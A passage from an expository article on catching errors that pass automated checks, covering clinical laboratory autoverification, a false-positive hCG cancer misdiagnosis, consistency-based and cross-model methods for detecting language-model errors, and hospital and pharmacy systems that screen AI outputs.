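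The 85% figure includes only errors that somebody eventually found. Valenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding cases was imperfect, and Astion notes that pathologists who examine their own hospitals typically find mislabelling rates four to six times the published ones. If laboratories learned of only one in four of the errors they released, there would be 60 released errors for every 85 caught, instead of 15, and the true share caught would be 59%.

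### The 43 errors at Bellvitge

The change limits of Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro for five tests (potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin) together caught all 43 known errors at Bellvitge. No single limit came close to catching them all. The one for potassium flagged 64% of the faulty reports in which the laboratory had measured potassium, and the one for creatinine 58%. Different tests caught different kinds of error. Potassium and glucose were good at detecting drip contamination, while creatinine caught ten of the twelve mislabelled specimens.

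However, the laboratory's usual plausibility review had already found all 43. When staff suspected contamination or mislabelling, they asked for a second specimen and compared the results to decide whether the first had been wrong. If a nurse had swapped the tubes of two patients with similar values, nobody would have asked for a second specimen.

If there were 100 errors in those months and the review caught 43, the new limits might catch all of the other 57 or none. Their true detection rate could be anywhere from 43% to 100%, and the score would be perfect either way. The score measures how well the new limits agree with the old review. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro use it in roughly this way when they write that the limits had to be at least as good as the existing system.

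The study also does not report the false alarm rate of the combined limits. Each limit flags about 10% of ordinary changes. If the changes were independent, five limits together would flag 41% of ordinary reports, and all 18 limits in the published tables would flag 85%. Results of different tests often change together, so the real figures are probably lower. But a set of rules that flags most reports will also flag most of the faulty ones, even if it flags faulty reports no more often than ordinary ones.

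### Automatic release in service

Autoverification greatly reduces the number of results that people have to review. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, followed a system for four blood-clotting tests at a large hospital in Shenyang, China. In its first six months, the system released 79% of 83,699 samples without human review. Turnaround time fell to 101 minutes, from 126 in earlier months.

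The hospital had first run the software for two months alongside two human reviewers, who still checked every report. Of 13,949 samples in the first month, the software passed five that the reviewers would have held because they suspected a small clot that the analyser had not detected. A clot uses up fibrinogen, the protein from which it forms, so the remaining liquid takes longer to clot. In these five samples, fibrinogen was low and a clotting time was long, but each value was within its own limits. The team added a cross-check for that combination, and in the second month the software passed nothing that the reviewers would have held. It held 3,038 samples that month, and the reviewers agreed that 892 of them (29%) should be held.

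The zero in the second month comes from comparing the software's decisions with those of two people who looked at the same numbers. If a wrong result looked normal to them, the study counted its release as correct. Most evaluations of autoverification have this limitation, because they test whether the software holds the results a person would hold.

People also disagree about which results to hold. Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022), in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, applied their rules to about two million past results at a Turkish university hospital. The rules passed 77% with the reference interval as the limit, and 85% with limits set at the 2nd and 98th percentiles of past results. On 328 reports, the system agreed with each of seven reviewers 79% to 88% of the time. Much of that agreement could occur by chance, because the system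 passed 78% of these reports, and a reviewer who passed the same share at random would agree with it about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges reach, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.63, so the system agreed much more with some reviewers than with others.

Systems that release more reports automatically usually miss more of the reports that need review. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* compares two versions of a system with the verdicts of an expert panel on 20,996 reports from 20 hospitals. The revised version uses limits based on the distribution of past results.

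| | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports released automatically | 49.5% | 73.9% |
| Released, of the 1,808 reports the panel would have held | 203 (11%) | 442 (24%) |
| Held reports that the panel would also have held | 15% | 25% |

The revision released 5,117 more reports, which would have saved a lot of work, but the panel would have held 239 of them. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of those 239 were wrong and how much harm they could do. The panel's verdicts alone aren't enough to determine this, since a person may also hold a correct result because it is unusual.

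Software trained on a specialist's decisions can agree with that specialist much more closely. *Artificial Neural Network Approach in Laboratory Test Reporting* describes an experimental model that, after three rounds of training, released 91% of the results the specialist would have released and none the specialist had refused. Kappa was 0.95. But such a model also learns to miss the problems that the specialist misses.

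Once a system is running, a laboratory can check a random sample of the results it releases. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports a trial in which two senior technologists reviewed 151 of 4,540 released specimens and found no errors. This does not rule out a low error rate, because if 2% of released specimens were wrong, a sample of 151 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. The system later released 43,224 specimens in three months of service, and a 2% error rate would mean more than 850 of them were wrong. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, the technologists would have to review about 3,000 specimens without finding an error.

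### Diluted blood counts

Laboratories are known to miss many specimens contaminated by fluid from a drip. If infusion fluid makes up 13% of a specimen, the haemoglobin, platelets and white cells all read 13% too low. A patient with a haemoglobin of 8.0 grams per decilitre then appears to have 6.96, and doctors often give a transfusion below 7. Bellvitge's delta limits are a fall of 18% for haemoglobin and 43% for platelets and white cells, so a dilution of this size would pass all three.

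Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, searched for contaminated specimens in the records of two American institutions, in Utah and St Louis. They looked at series of three blood counts from the same patient, each taken no more than 48 hours after the previous one. If IV fluid has diluted the middle specimen, all the values fall together, then recover in the next properly drawn specimen. To train a machine-learning model to recognise this pattern, the team mathematically diluted the middle specimen in half of the series. They then tested the model on 1,000 real, expert-reviewed series from each institution.

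In one year of inpatient data, the model flagged 2,208 series in Utah (2.0%) and 7,559 in St Louis (2.3%). The median dilution was 13% at one site and 14% at the other. The laboratories had reported the middle count in every flagged series without a comment.

The true share is probably about twice as high. The team set a strict threshold so that about 81% of flags would be right, which meant the model found only 40% of the contaminated series in Utah and 35% in St Louis. Correcting for false flags and missed cases gives a rate of roughly 4% to 5%, which fits an earlier study in which experts read a random sample by hand and found about 4%. Chemistry tests also support the finding, since 82% of the chemistry tubes drawn within five minutes of an apparently diluted blood count were contaminated too.

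Maucione and colleagues then looked at transfusions that followed a flagged count. They called a transfusion potentially unnecessary if haemoglobin afterwards was above 8 and higher than in both earlier counts. These criteria fit 686 transfusions in Utah and 1,690 in St Louis, or 9% and 6% of those with a complete series. Experts who read the patients' records agreed in 158 of 165 cases, but the team had developed the criteria on the same set of transfusions, so this agreement may be overstated. Transfusion also makes contamination harder to identify, because it raises haemoglobin just as a clean second specimen would. Among transfused patients, only about 54% of the model's contamination flags were right. The study therefore gives good evidence that contamination is common and often goes unnoticed, but weaker evidence about how many transfusions it causes.

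A laboratory could not have used this model to hold back the results, because the model needs the next blood count. At the time of release, a fall of 13% could equally be due to bleeding. Fewer than half of all counts had both an earlier and a later count close enough to compare. The method is useful for finding wards where contamination is frequent. It also estimates how many errors passed every rule, a figure laboratories rarely have.

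### A false result that repeats

Testing a fresh blood sample can reveal that the first was contaminated, but some wrong results recur in every sample. In January 1998 Jennifer Rufer, a 22-year-old woman in Washington State, saw a doctor about irregular bleeding. A blood test was positive for human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), a hormone that the placenta makes during pregnancy and that some rare tumours also make. An ultrasound showed no fetus, so her doctors suspected a tumour that spreads quickly but is curable if treated early.

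Scans found no tumour either, but her hCG stayed between 250 and 350 units, when it should be below 5 in a woman who is not pregnant. *Trusting numbers* (White, 2002) reports that many months of chemotherapy left the level unchanged. Surgeons removed her uterus and later part of a lung, and pathologists found no cancer in either. The hospital repeated the test 44 times, and the result was high each time (The Seattle Times, *Trial unraveling woman's misdiagnosis*, 2001). Results from a different manufacturer's kit and a review of her blood at Yale University then led the doctors to conclude that she had probably never had cancer.

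The test uses two antibodies made in animals, which attach to different parts of the hCG molecule. One is fixed to a surface and the other carries a marker. When hCG joins them, the marker stays on the surface and the analyser measures it. Some people have antibodies that bind to animal antibodies. These can join the two test antibodies when no hCG is present, producing a false positive result. Manufacturers add substances to block this, but the substances don't always work. White cites estimates that up to 40% of people have such antibodies and that they, or similar interference, may affect 0.5% or more of results from tests of this type.

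The ordinary rules had little chance of exposing the error:

- The control samples contained no such antibodies, so the analyser passed its controls and measured most other patients correctly.
- A limit check could show that the result was abnormal for a woman who was not pregnant, which the doctors already knew. It was an entirely ordinary value for the test. Cole (2009), in *New discoveries on the biology and detection of human chorionic gonadotropin*, gives a median of 239 units on the day a pregnant woman first misses her period.
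- The results hardly changed, so they stayed within any delta limit.
- Repeating the test brought the same antibodies together again, so the 44 results amounted to little more evidence than one.

The steady hCG level was itself suspicious, because hCG can double in about two days in early pregnancy, and a tumour would normally grow or respond to chemotherapy. The doctors took it as a sign that the treatment was failing. White quotes the hospital's head of obstetrics as saying that with a familiar test, "you just don't question the test". Laboratories set delta limits to catch large changes, but a rule that also held results for changing too little might have prompted doubts about the result.

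Rotmensch and Cole studied 12 women with the same diagnosis and found that all of their results were false. Most had already had surgery, chemotherapy or both. The researchers used several comparisons that do not share the test's weakness:

1. They tested urine. Real hCG passes into urine, but the interfering antibodies are too large to do so. The women had hCG in their blood results and none in their urine.
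2. They measured the same blood with tests from different manufacturers. The results varied widely, because each test uses different antibodies and different blocking substances.
3. They diluted the blood. Real hCG falls in proportion, so half the concentration gives half the result. These results did not.

All 12 women met the first two criteria, and the researchers had all further treatment stopped. They recommended requiring a urine test before treatment for this cancer. CBS News reported that Rufer's doctor tried a separate test only after treatment had begun.

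Cole writes that between 1999 and 2002 doctors wrongly assumed that hundreds of women had cancer, and attributes most of these errors to one widely used test, the AxSym from Abbott Laboratories. Its blocking substance was in the liquid for diluting samples but not in the antibody reagents, so undiluted samples had no protection. Abbott corrected this after a series of lawsuits. At Rufer's trial the company argued that the doctors should have known that such tests can be wrong. Eschenbach (2001) replied in *The Rufer verdict*, a statement for the university, that Abbott should have warned them. The jury awarded US$32 million against both the hospital and Abbott.

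Doctors still have to interpret the additional tests with care. Cole warns that the urine tests sold in the United States were too insensitive to be meaningful when the blood level was below about 150 units, so a negative urine test could not rule out real hCG in that range. Persistent low results are also sometimes true. Of 319 such cases referred to Cole's specialist service, 91 were false positives and 23 were cancers, while most of the others had harmless sources such as the pituitary gland. A rule that dismissed any unexplained, steady hCG result as false would have missed the 23 cancers.

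## Experiments that use disagreement between answers to find AI errors

Many AI outputs have no earlier value, related figures or source document to compare with, but software can ask the same question again, or put it to a different model, and compare the answers. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but its guesses often vary. In experiments, comparing answers catches many errors that a model states with full confidence. It also misses many, because a model can repeat a mistake and different models can make the same one.

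### How an agreement check works

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A check takes four steps:

1. Ask the question several times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.
4. Hold the answer if the spread exceeds a threshold.

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1920 Summer Olympics, and five attempts give "Antwerp", "Antwerp, Belgium", "The host was Antwerp", "Brussels" and "Paris". The first three mean the same thing, so sorting the answers by meaning gives groups of three, one and one. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers in the largest group, here 60%. Disagreement can also be measured by the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they scatter.

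| How five answers split | Largest group | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 60% | 1.37 |
| All different | 20% | 2.32 |

With a threshold of 1 bit, the software would hold the correct answer, "Antwerp". The entropy also depends on how the answers are grouped. A program that compared the exact text would find five different answers here and an entropy of 2.32 bits. Researchers therefore often use another model to judge whether two answers imply each other.

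SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares a model's answer with other samples from the same model and treats statements that those samples don't support as likely errors. To measure semantic entropy, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) group answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, much as in the example.

Both methods assume that a correct answer resembles the other samples more than a wrong one does. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. The assumption often held, but how well depended on the task and the similarity measure. They point out that a difference in dataset averages is not enough, because a check has to work on individual questions.

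### Asking one model several times

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited a small language model that runs on Apple devices and is offered by Apple to app developers in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, yet about two thirds of its answers were wrong. Its stated confidence was no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.47). Users would have had little chance of spotting the errors themselves, since a classifier using 15 visible features of the answers, such as length and hedging words, reached an AUC of only 0.55.

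Comparing five samples worked much better than using the model's stated confidence, with AUCs of 0.75 versus 0.53 on trivia questions and 0.79 versus 0.52 on arithmetic problems in the same test. Response length was also a fairly good signal on the arithmetic problems (AUC 0.68), probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard, but it was useless on trivia.

The team then had the software withhold an answer when the samples disagreed too much. On 76 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, the share of confident invented answers fell from 75% to under 3%. But software that withheld every answer would do even better on this set, so the results on 103 ordinary factual questions are more informative. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

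| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 59 | 44 |
| Released after the check | 5 | 24 |

The detection rate was therefore about 92%, but the false alarm rate was about 45%, and users received an answer to only 28% of the questions. This may be worthwhile with a model that is wrong more than half the time. But if only 1% of its answers were wrong, the same detection and false alarm rates would mean that only about 2% of the held answers contained an error.

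The balance varies widely between models. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested several small models on trivia questions and withheld answers when samples disagreed. The table gives wrong and correct answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | Wrong, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5%, 1.7% | 55.5%, 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8%, 2.1% | 79.9%, 58.4% |
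| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0%, 11.3% | 77.0%, 74.0% |

With Qwen2.5-3B, the check removed nearly all the errors but also almost three quarters of the correct answers. With Gemma-2-9B, it kept most of the correct answers but released half of the errors.

Altinisik and colleagues also trained the models to check their own answers. A trained model drafts an answer, generates a related question, answers the original question again and declines to answer if the two answers conflict. With one version of this training, Qwen2.5-3B answered 13.7% of questions incorrectly and 50.0% correctly, a much better balance than with the ordinary check. Gemma-2-9B answered 9.7% incorrectly and 74.3% correctly, almost the same as with the ordinary check.

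### Asking a second model

A second model may know something that the first doesn't. In the method of Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer but writes nothing. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), so software can look up how likely the second model finds each token of the answer. The score is

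exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability of each token. For a one-token answer, the score is 1.25 if the second model gives it a probability of 80%, and 50 if it gives it 2%. In one example, the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, so the score is high and the software flags the answer. The correct year is 1941.

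On multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty was slightly better, at 0.78 compared with 0.75. The next table compares the score with three other methods, but only for pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points.

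| Method | Exam questions | Trivia | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's probability for the answer | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Asking the second model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Comparing the two answers works best overall, although it takes more computation because the second model has to write its own answer. Asking the second model for a verdict barely works, at least with models this small (8 billion parameters or fewer).

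These results somewhat overstate the method's usefulness because the second model was never less accurate than the first. In one pair, the second model solved 90% of the arithmetic problems and the first solved 24%, so a user with access to both would do better to use the second model's answers. The method is more useful when neither model is clearly better, but the evidence for those cases is mixed. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of similar size from another developer, on exam questions, the AUC was 0.90. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia, where the two were almost equally accurate, the AUC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

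### Checking one fact at a time

An answer may contain several facts, and disagreement between whole answers doesn't show which one is wrong. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, check them separately:

1. Software marks the names, dates and numbers in the answer.
2. A small model writes a question about each of them.
3. A language model answers these questions.
4. Another model compares the new answers with the original facts, and the software flags any that differ.
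5. If a fact matches, the software looks at the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It flags the fact anyway if they are about equal, because the model was then probably guessing.

For example, a model writes that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Asked separately for the years, it gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the software flags the years but not the country.

The key-fact method needed 3.8 model calls per answer on average, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. With one of the models, it took 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4. The two methods were about equally accurate overall on short questions, but on 238 biographies written by an older model, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 and the key-fact method scored 0.86.

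These scores are areas under a precision-recall curve. On this measure, a check that flags answers at random scores the share of answers that are wrong, not 0.5. In one test, a small model got 65% of the questions wrong, so random flagging would score about 0.65. The key-fact method scored 0.69, which is hardly better.

### Contradictions

Disagreement between samples only suggests an error, because one of the answers may well be right, but a contradiction between answers that must be consistent proves that at least one is wrong. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a bill this year and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, but they total 115%. Whatever the true probability is, the errors in the two forecasts total at least 15 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 or more, though the check doesn't show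 which. Forecasts of 70% and 30% would pass the check even if the bill's true chance of passing was only 20%.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2024 to evaluate models on tasks where people cannot judge the answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, extended the idea to two models that judge the same claims. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asked about each separately. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they share an error, and software can detect this without knowing which claim is true.

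The method finds only some of the shared errors. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of these pairs, both also accept the true claim, which exposes the error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are all wrong but consistent, so the method can't distinguish them from correct answers.

Across 15 models with openly available weights, contradictions at first seemed to reveal 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. This was partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything, and correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions could prove an error in only 2% to 11% of them. The check can find even fewer errors when a model rarely contradicts itself.

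The proof also requires the two claims to be exact opposites. "The patient is taller than 1.70 m" and "The patient is shorter than 1.70 m" are both false for someone who is exactly 1.70 m tall, so a model that rejects both has made no mistake. In practice, software would have to write the opposite claims and could make this kind of error.

### Repeatable answers that are wrong

In laboratory terms, agreement checks measure random error but not systematic error. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, ran such checks on three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They sent 726,000 requests for the reference intervals of 121 laboratory quantities, always for a 30-year-old man or woman, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg. For each quantity and sex, they asked each model 100 times in each of ten sessions over five days.

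They could use only about a third of the replies, covering 47 quantities, mainly because the models gave inconsistent units in the rest. In the usable replies, the median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 26.5% for the lower limit of the interval and 15.8% for the upper. By comparison, the analytical variation that Hong and colleagues use for potassium is 1.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's upper limits varied nearly four times as much as GPT-4o's.

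Some of the variation came from obvious mistakes. For the drug ciclosporin, one reply gave 3,500 to 14,000, which is the usual range of 50 to 200 nanograms per millilitre multiplied by the patient's weight. In other cases, two different intervals could both be right. The replies varied most for quantities that laboratories have not standardised, where the correct interval can depend on the measurement method.

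Meyer and colleagues measured repeatability, not accuracy. A model that gave 4.5 to 6.0 as the interval for potassium every time would have scored perfectly, although many healthy people's potassium is below 4.5.

The main weakness of agreement checks is that they can miss wrong answers that a model repeats. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, five samples will all agree on it only 8% of the time. If it gives that answer 95% of the time, they will all agree on it 77% of the time.

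*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often this happens. In a university course, 53 students put questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and sampled 50 answers per question. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Agreement counts as high if at least 80% of the sampled answers give the same option.

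| Model | Questions with high agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

Answers from GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with each other most often, but high agreement was of little use for judging whether they were correct. It was associated with a drop in the error rate from 52% to only 48%. Agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini, especially when the model wrote out its reasoning first. A few of the questions may have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the measured error rates.

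Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their scientific content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose option D only about 16% of the time, regardless of where the correct answer was. A model that favours a certain position will give matching answers for that reason alone. An agreement check on multiple-choice questions should therefore change the order of the options between samples, which would turn some of these confident errors into disagreement.

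Agreement can also save computing time. Ding calculated that stopping once the samples reached a consensus would have used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

In a related check, a model judges its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model changed a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered the new question. In other tests, it wrote a deliberately flawed explanation and later judged whether it was valid. The researchers counted how often the second response was consistent with the first.

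They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. On a consistency scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a rise of 0.2 goes with about 25% higher odds of a mistake in the fitted statistical model.

This result is tentative because it rests on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. Much of the link between consistency and mistakes comes from one test, in which a model approves an answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that approves almost anything will look consistent and also approve its own bad advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this habit from real consistency. Still, the study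 gives no reason to trust a model more because it approves its own work.

### Mistakes that models share

Like repeating a question to one model, asking a second model can miss errors, because different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

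Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, across more than 100 open-weight models. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and uses the probability a model gives each option. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

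Some of this overlap may come from the questions. One wrong option may be much more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. Accurate models make few other errors, so such questions may explain part of the trend.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an extreme case in which all 37 tested models gave wrong answers to 160 of about 12,000 exam questions. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong options.

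*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine AI judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the number of independent votes to which such a panel is equivalent is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. About half of these shared errors occurred because the judges saw contradictions where there were none.

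Models can also be confident in the errors they share. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected from how often each model chose each letter. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, too few to rule out chance. In most cases where two models chose the same wrong option, each had also given that answer in most of its own samples, so comparing the models with each other or comparing each model's repeated answers would have raised little suspicion.

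### More independent comparisons

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families, meaning groups of related models from one developer, did not consistently reduce how often both accepted the same false claim. They used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

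The benefit was small because the number of shared errors also depends on how many errors each model makes. A more accurate second model from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family. A second opinion was worth having even though disagreement exposed only about 40% of the errors of the better classifier in each pair.

The classifiers jointly accepted about 9% of false claims, compared with 13% for the models' written answers. They did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false claims that both classifiers accepted. It reached an AUC of 0.82 on data like its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. An organisation would need examples of shared errors from its own work to train such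 a detector well.

Tools and outside sources are more promising because they can supply evidence that comes from neither model. A calculator doesn't make a language model's arithmetic mistakes, and running a program can show that it fails even if five models rated the code correct. Searching for a cited article can expose an invented reference that two models failed to flag. Similarly, the doctors who treated women with false hCG results could have found the error with a urine test instead of another blood test of the same kind.

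How independent such evidence is depends on where it comes from. Two models that search the web may rely on the same mistaken page, or on different pages that copied the error from one another. If a model chooses the search terms or writes the program's tests, its misunderstanding can also affect the evidence. There may be nothing to look up for a forecast or a judgement about a new case.

### Long and open-ended answers

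Most of these experiments use questions with one short correct answer, which makes the samples easy to group and mark. Longer answers are harder to mark even when the question is simple. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building in Washington but wrongly dated it to 1952. It was built between 1871 and 1888. The key-fact method flagged the date, but the benchmark counted this as a false alarm because the question asked only for the name.

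Tests on summaries have a similar problem. Xiao and colleagues treat a summary as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference summary. A summary that changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg shares almost all its words with the correct version, so it would probably count as correct. An agreement check based on shared words would also give it nearly the same score as the other samples, even if most of them had the right dose.

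False alarms also become more likely as the number of statements grows. If a check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct statement, and these mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 92% of reports with 50 correct statements. Holding a whole report for a single disagreement would then leave few reports to release, although a person who sees only the flagged statements might still save time.

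When an AI is asked for advice or a plan, several different answers can all be good, so disagreement between them may reveal little about their quality. Agreement can also mislead. If five summaries of a patient's record all leave out an allergy, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

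## AI systems in use that screen each output

Hospitals, pharmacies and companies already release AI outputs after automated checks, and people review only some of the outputs. Published accounts of these systems usually include how many outputs the checks held back or how many errors staff corrected, but rarely how many errors passed every check.

### Colonoscopy intervals at a Boston hospital

Doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had used letters and scanned reports to record when each patient should return for another colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. When the hospital changed its records system, it originally planned to enter a default interval. In over 70% of cases, the default would have been longer than the patient needed.

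Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow*, describe what the hospital did instead. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the documents of 118,181 patients in about nine hours, at a cost of about $12,000. For each patient it returned a number, a unit (months or years) and the type of document. The team checked the results in three layers:

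1. **Manual review.** Clinicians compared the model's answers with the documents for up to 100 patients. In a further set of 20 difficult cases, they found that an earlier model had read a recommendation to return at age 45 as an interval of 45 years.
2. **Field validation.** Staff listed the distinct values in each field instead of reading every record. In a run of 1,000 records, the list contained invalid entries such as "PARSE ERROR", often for patients too old for further screening. This layer found errors that occurred about once in 1,000 records.
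3. **Anomaly detection.** Software calculated each patient's age at the last colonoscopy and at the next one. Staff then looked for intervals under 6 months or over 10 years, and for patients who would be too old. The very short intervals usually belonged to clinic appointments, and in the very long ones the model had typically mistaken a calendar year for an interval. These errors occurred about once in 10,000 records.

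Each layer can find rarer errors than the one before because it covers more records. Someone who reads 100 records has less than a 10% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. A list of distinct values covers every record, but it exposes only values that look wrong by themselves. Calculating the patient's age at the next examination can also reveal an interval that may be acceptable at 50 but absurd at 85.

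The team also had two clinicians read 326 other notes independently. The model's F1 score on these was 0.89. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right (0.87), with recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds (0.92). An F1 of 0.89 probably doesn't mean that more than a tenth of patients received a wrong interval, because the team may have averaged F1 over the different intervals, as it did in an earlier test. Rare intervals would then count as much as common ones, so a few mistakes on them would lower the score considerably. This would also explain the wide confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.92. On a separate set of 21,172 patients, the model agreed with a conventional rule-based program 96.1% of the time. Where they differed by more than six months, the model was usually right.

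In two of the 326 notes, the model reported a colonoscopy interval, such as 3 months or 7 years, although the letter recommended no colonoscopy. One letter mentioned an upper endoscopy in two to three years, a liver ultrasound every six months and a clinic visit in three months, and the model assigned the three months to a colonoscopy. A limit of 6 months to 10 years holds the 3-month interval but passes the 7-year one. Calculating the age at recall wouldn't catch the 7 years either, because a 55-year-old patient would return at 62, which is an ordinary age for a colonoscopy. Checking whether the number appears near the word "colonoscopy" in the letter might catch it.

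Two invented intervals in 326 notes would correspond to about 725 among all 118,181 patients, but the sample is so small that the true number could be from about 90 to 2,600. The rates for the second and third layers correspond to only about 118 and 12 patients, so the errors those layers found may be a small part of the total.

Each interval in the new system has a comment that names the source document and asks the doctor to confirm the interval. Doctors' feedback after the upload was generally positive, but a doctor has little reason to open the old letter when the interval looks normal. Even with several hundred invented intervals, the result is probably much better than the original plan, which would have given most patients an interval that was too long.

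### Pharmacy directions and drug names

At Amazon's online pharmacy, technicians retype doctors' directions in a standard form and a pharmacist checks them. An error that the pharmacist sends back for correction is a "near miss". Such errors can be dangerous. For example, methotrexate taken daily instead of weekly can kill. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests the standard text. A small language model picks out the verb, dose, route and frequency, and fixed rules assemble them into a sentence. The software makes no suggestion if:

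- a component contradicts the pharmacy's database of medicines;
- a component has more than one value;
- there is a dose but no verb;
- the frequency is missing;
- the medicine is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

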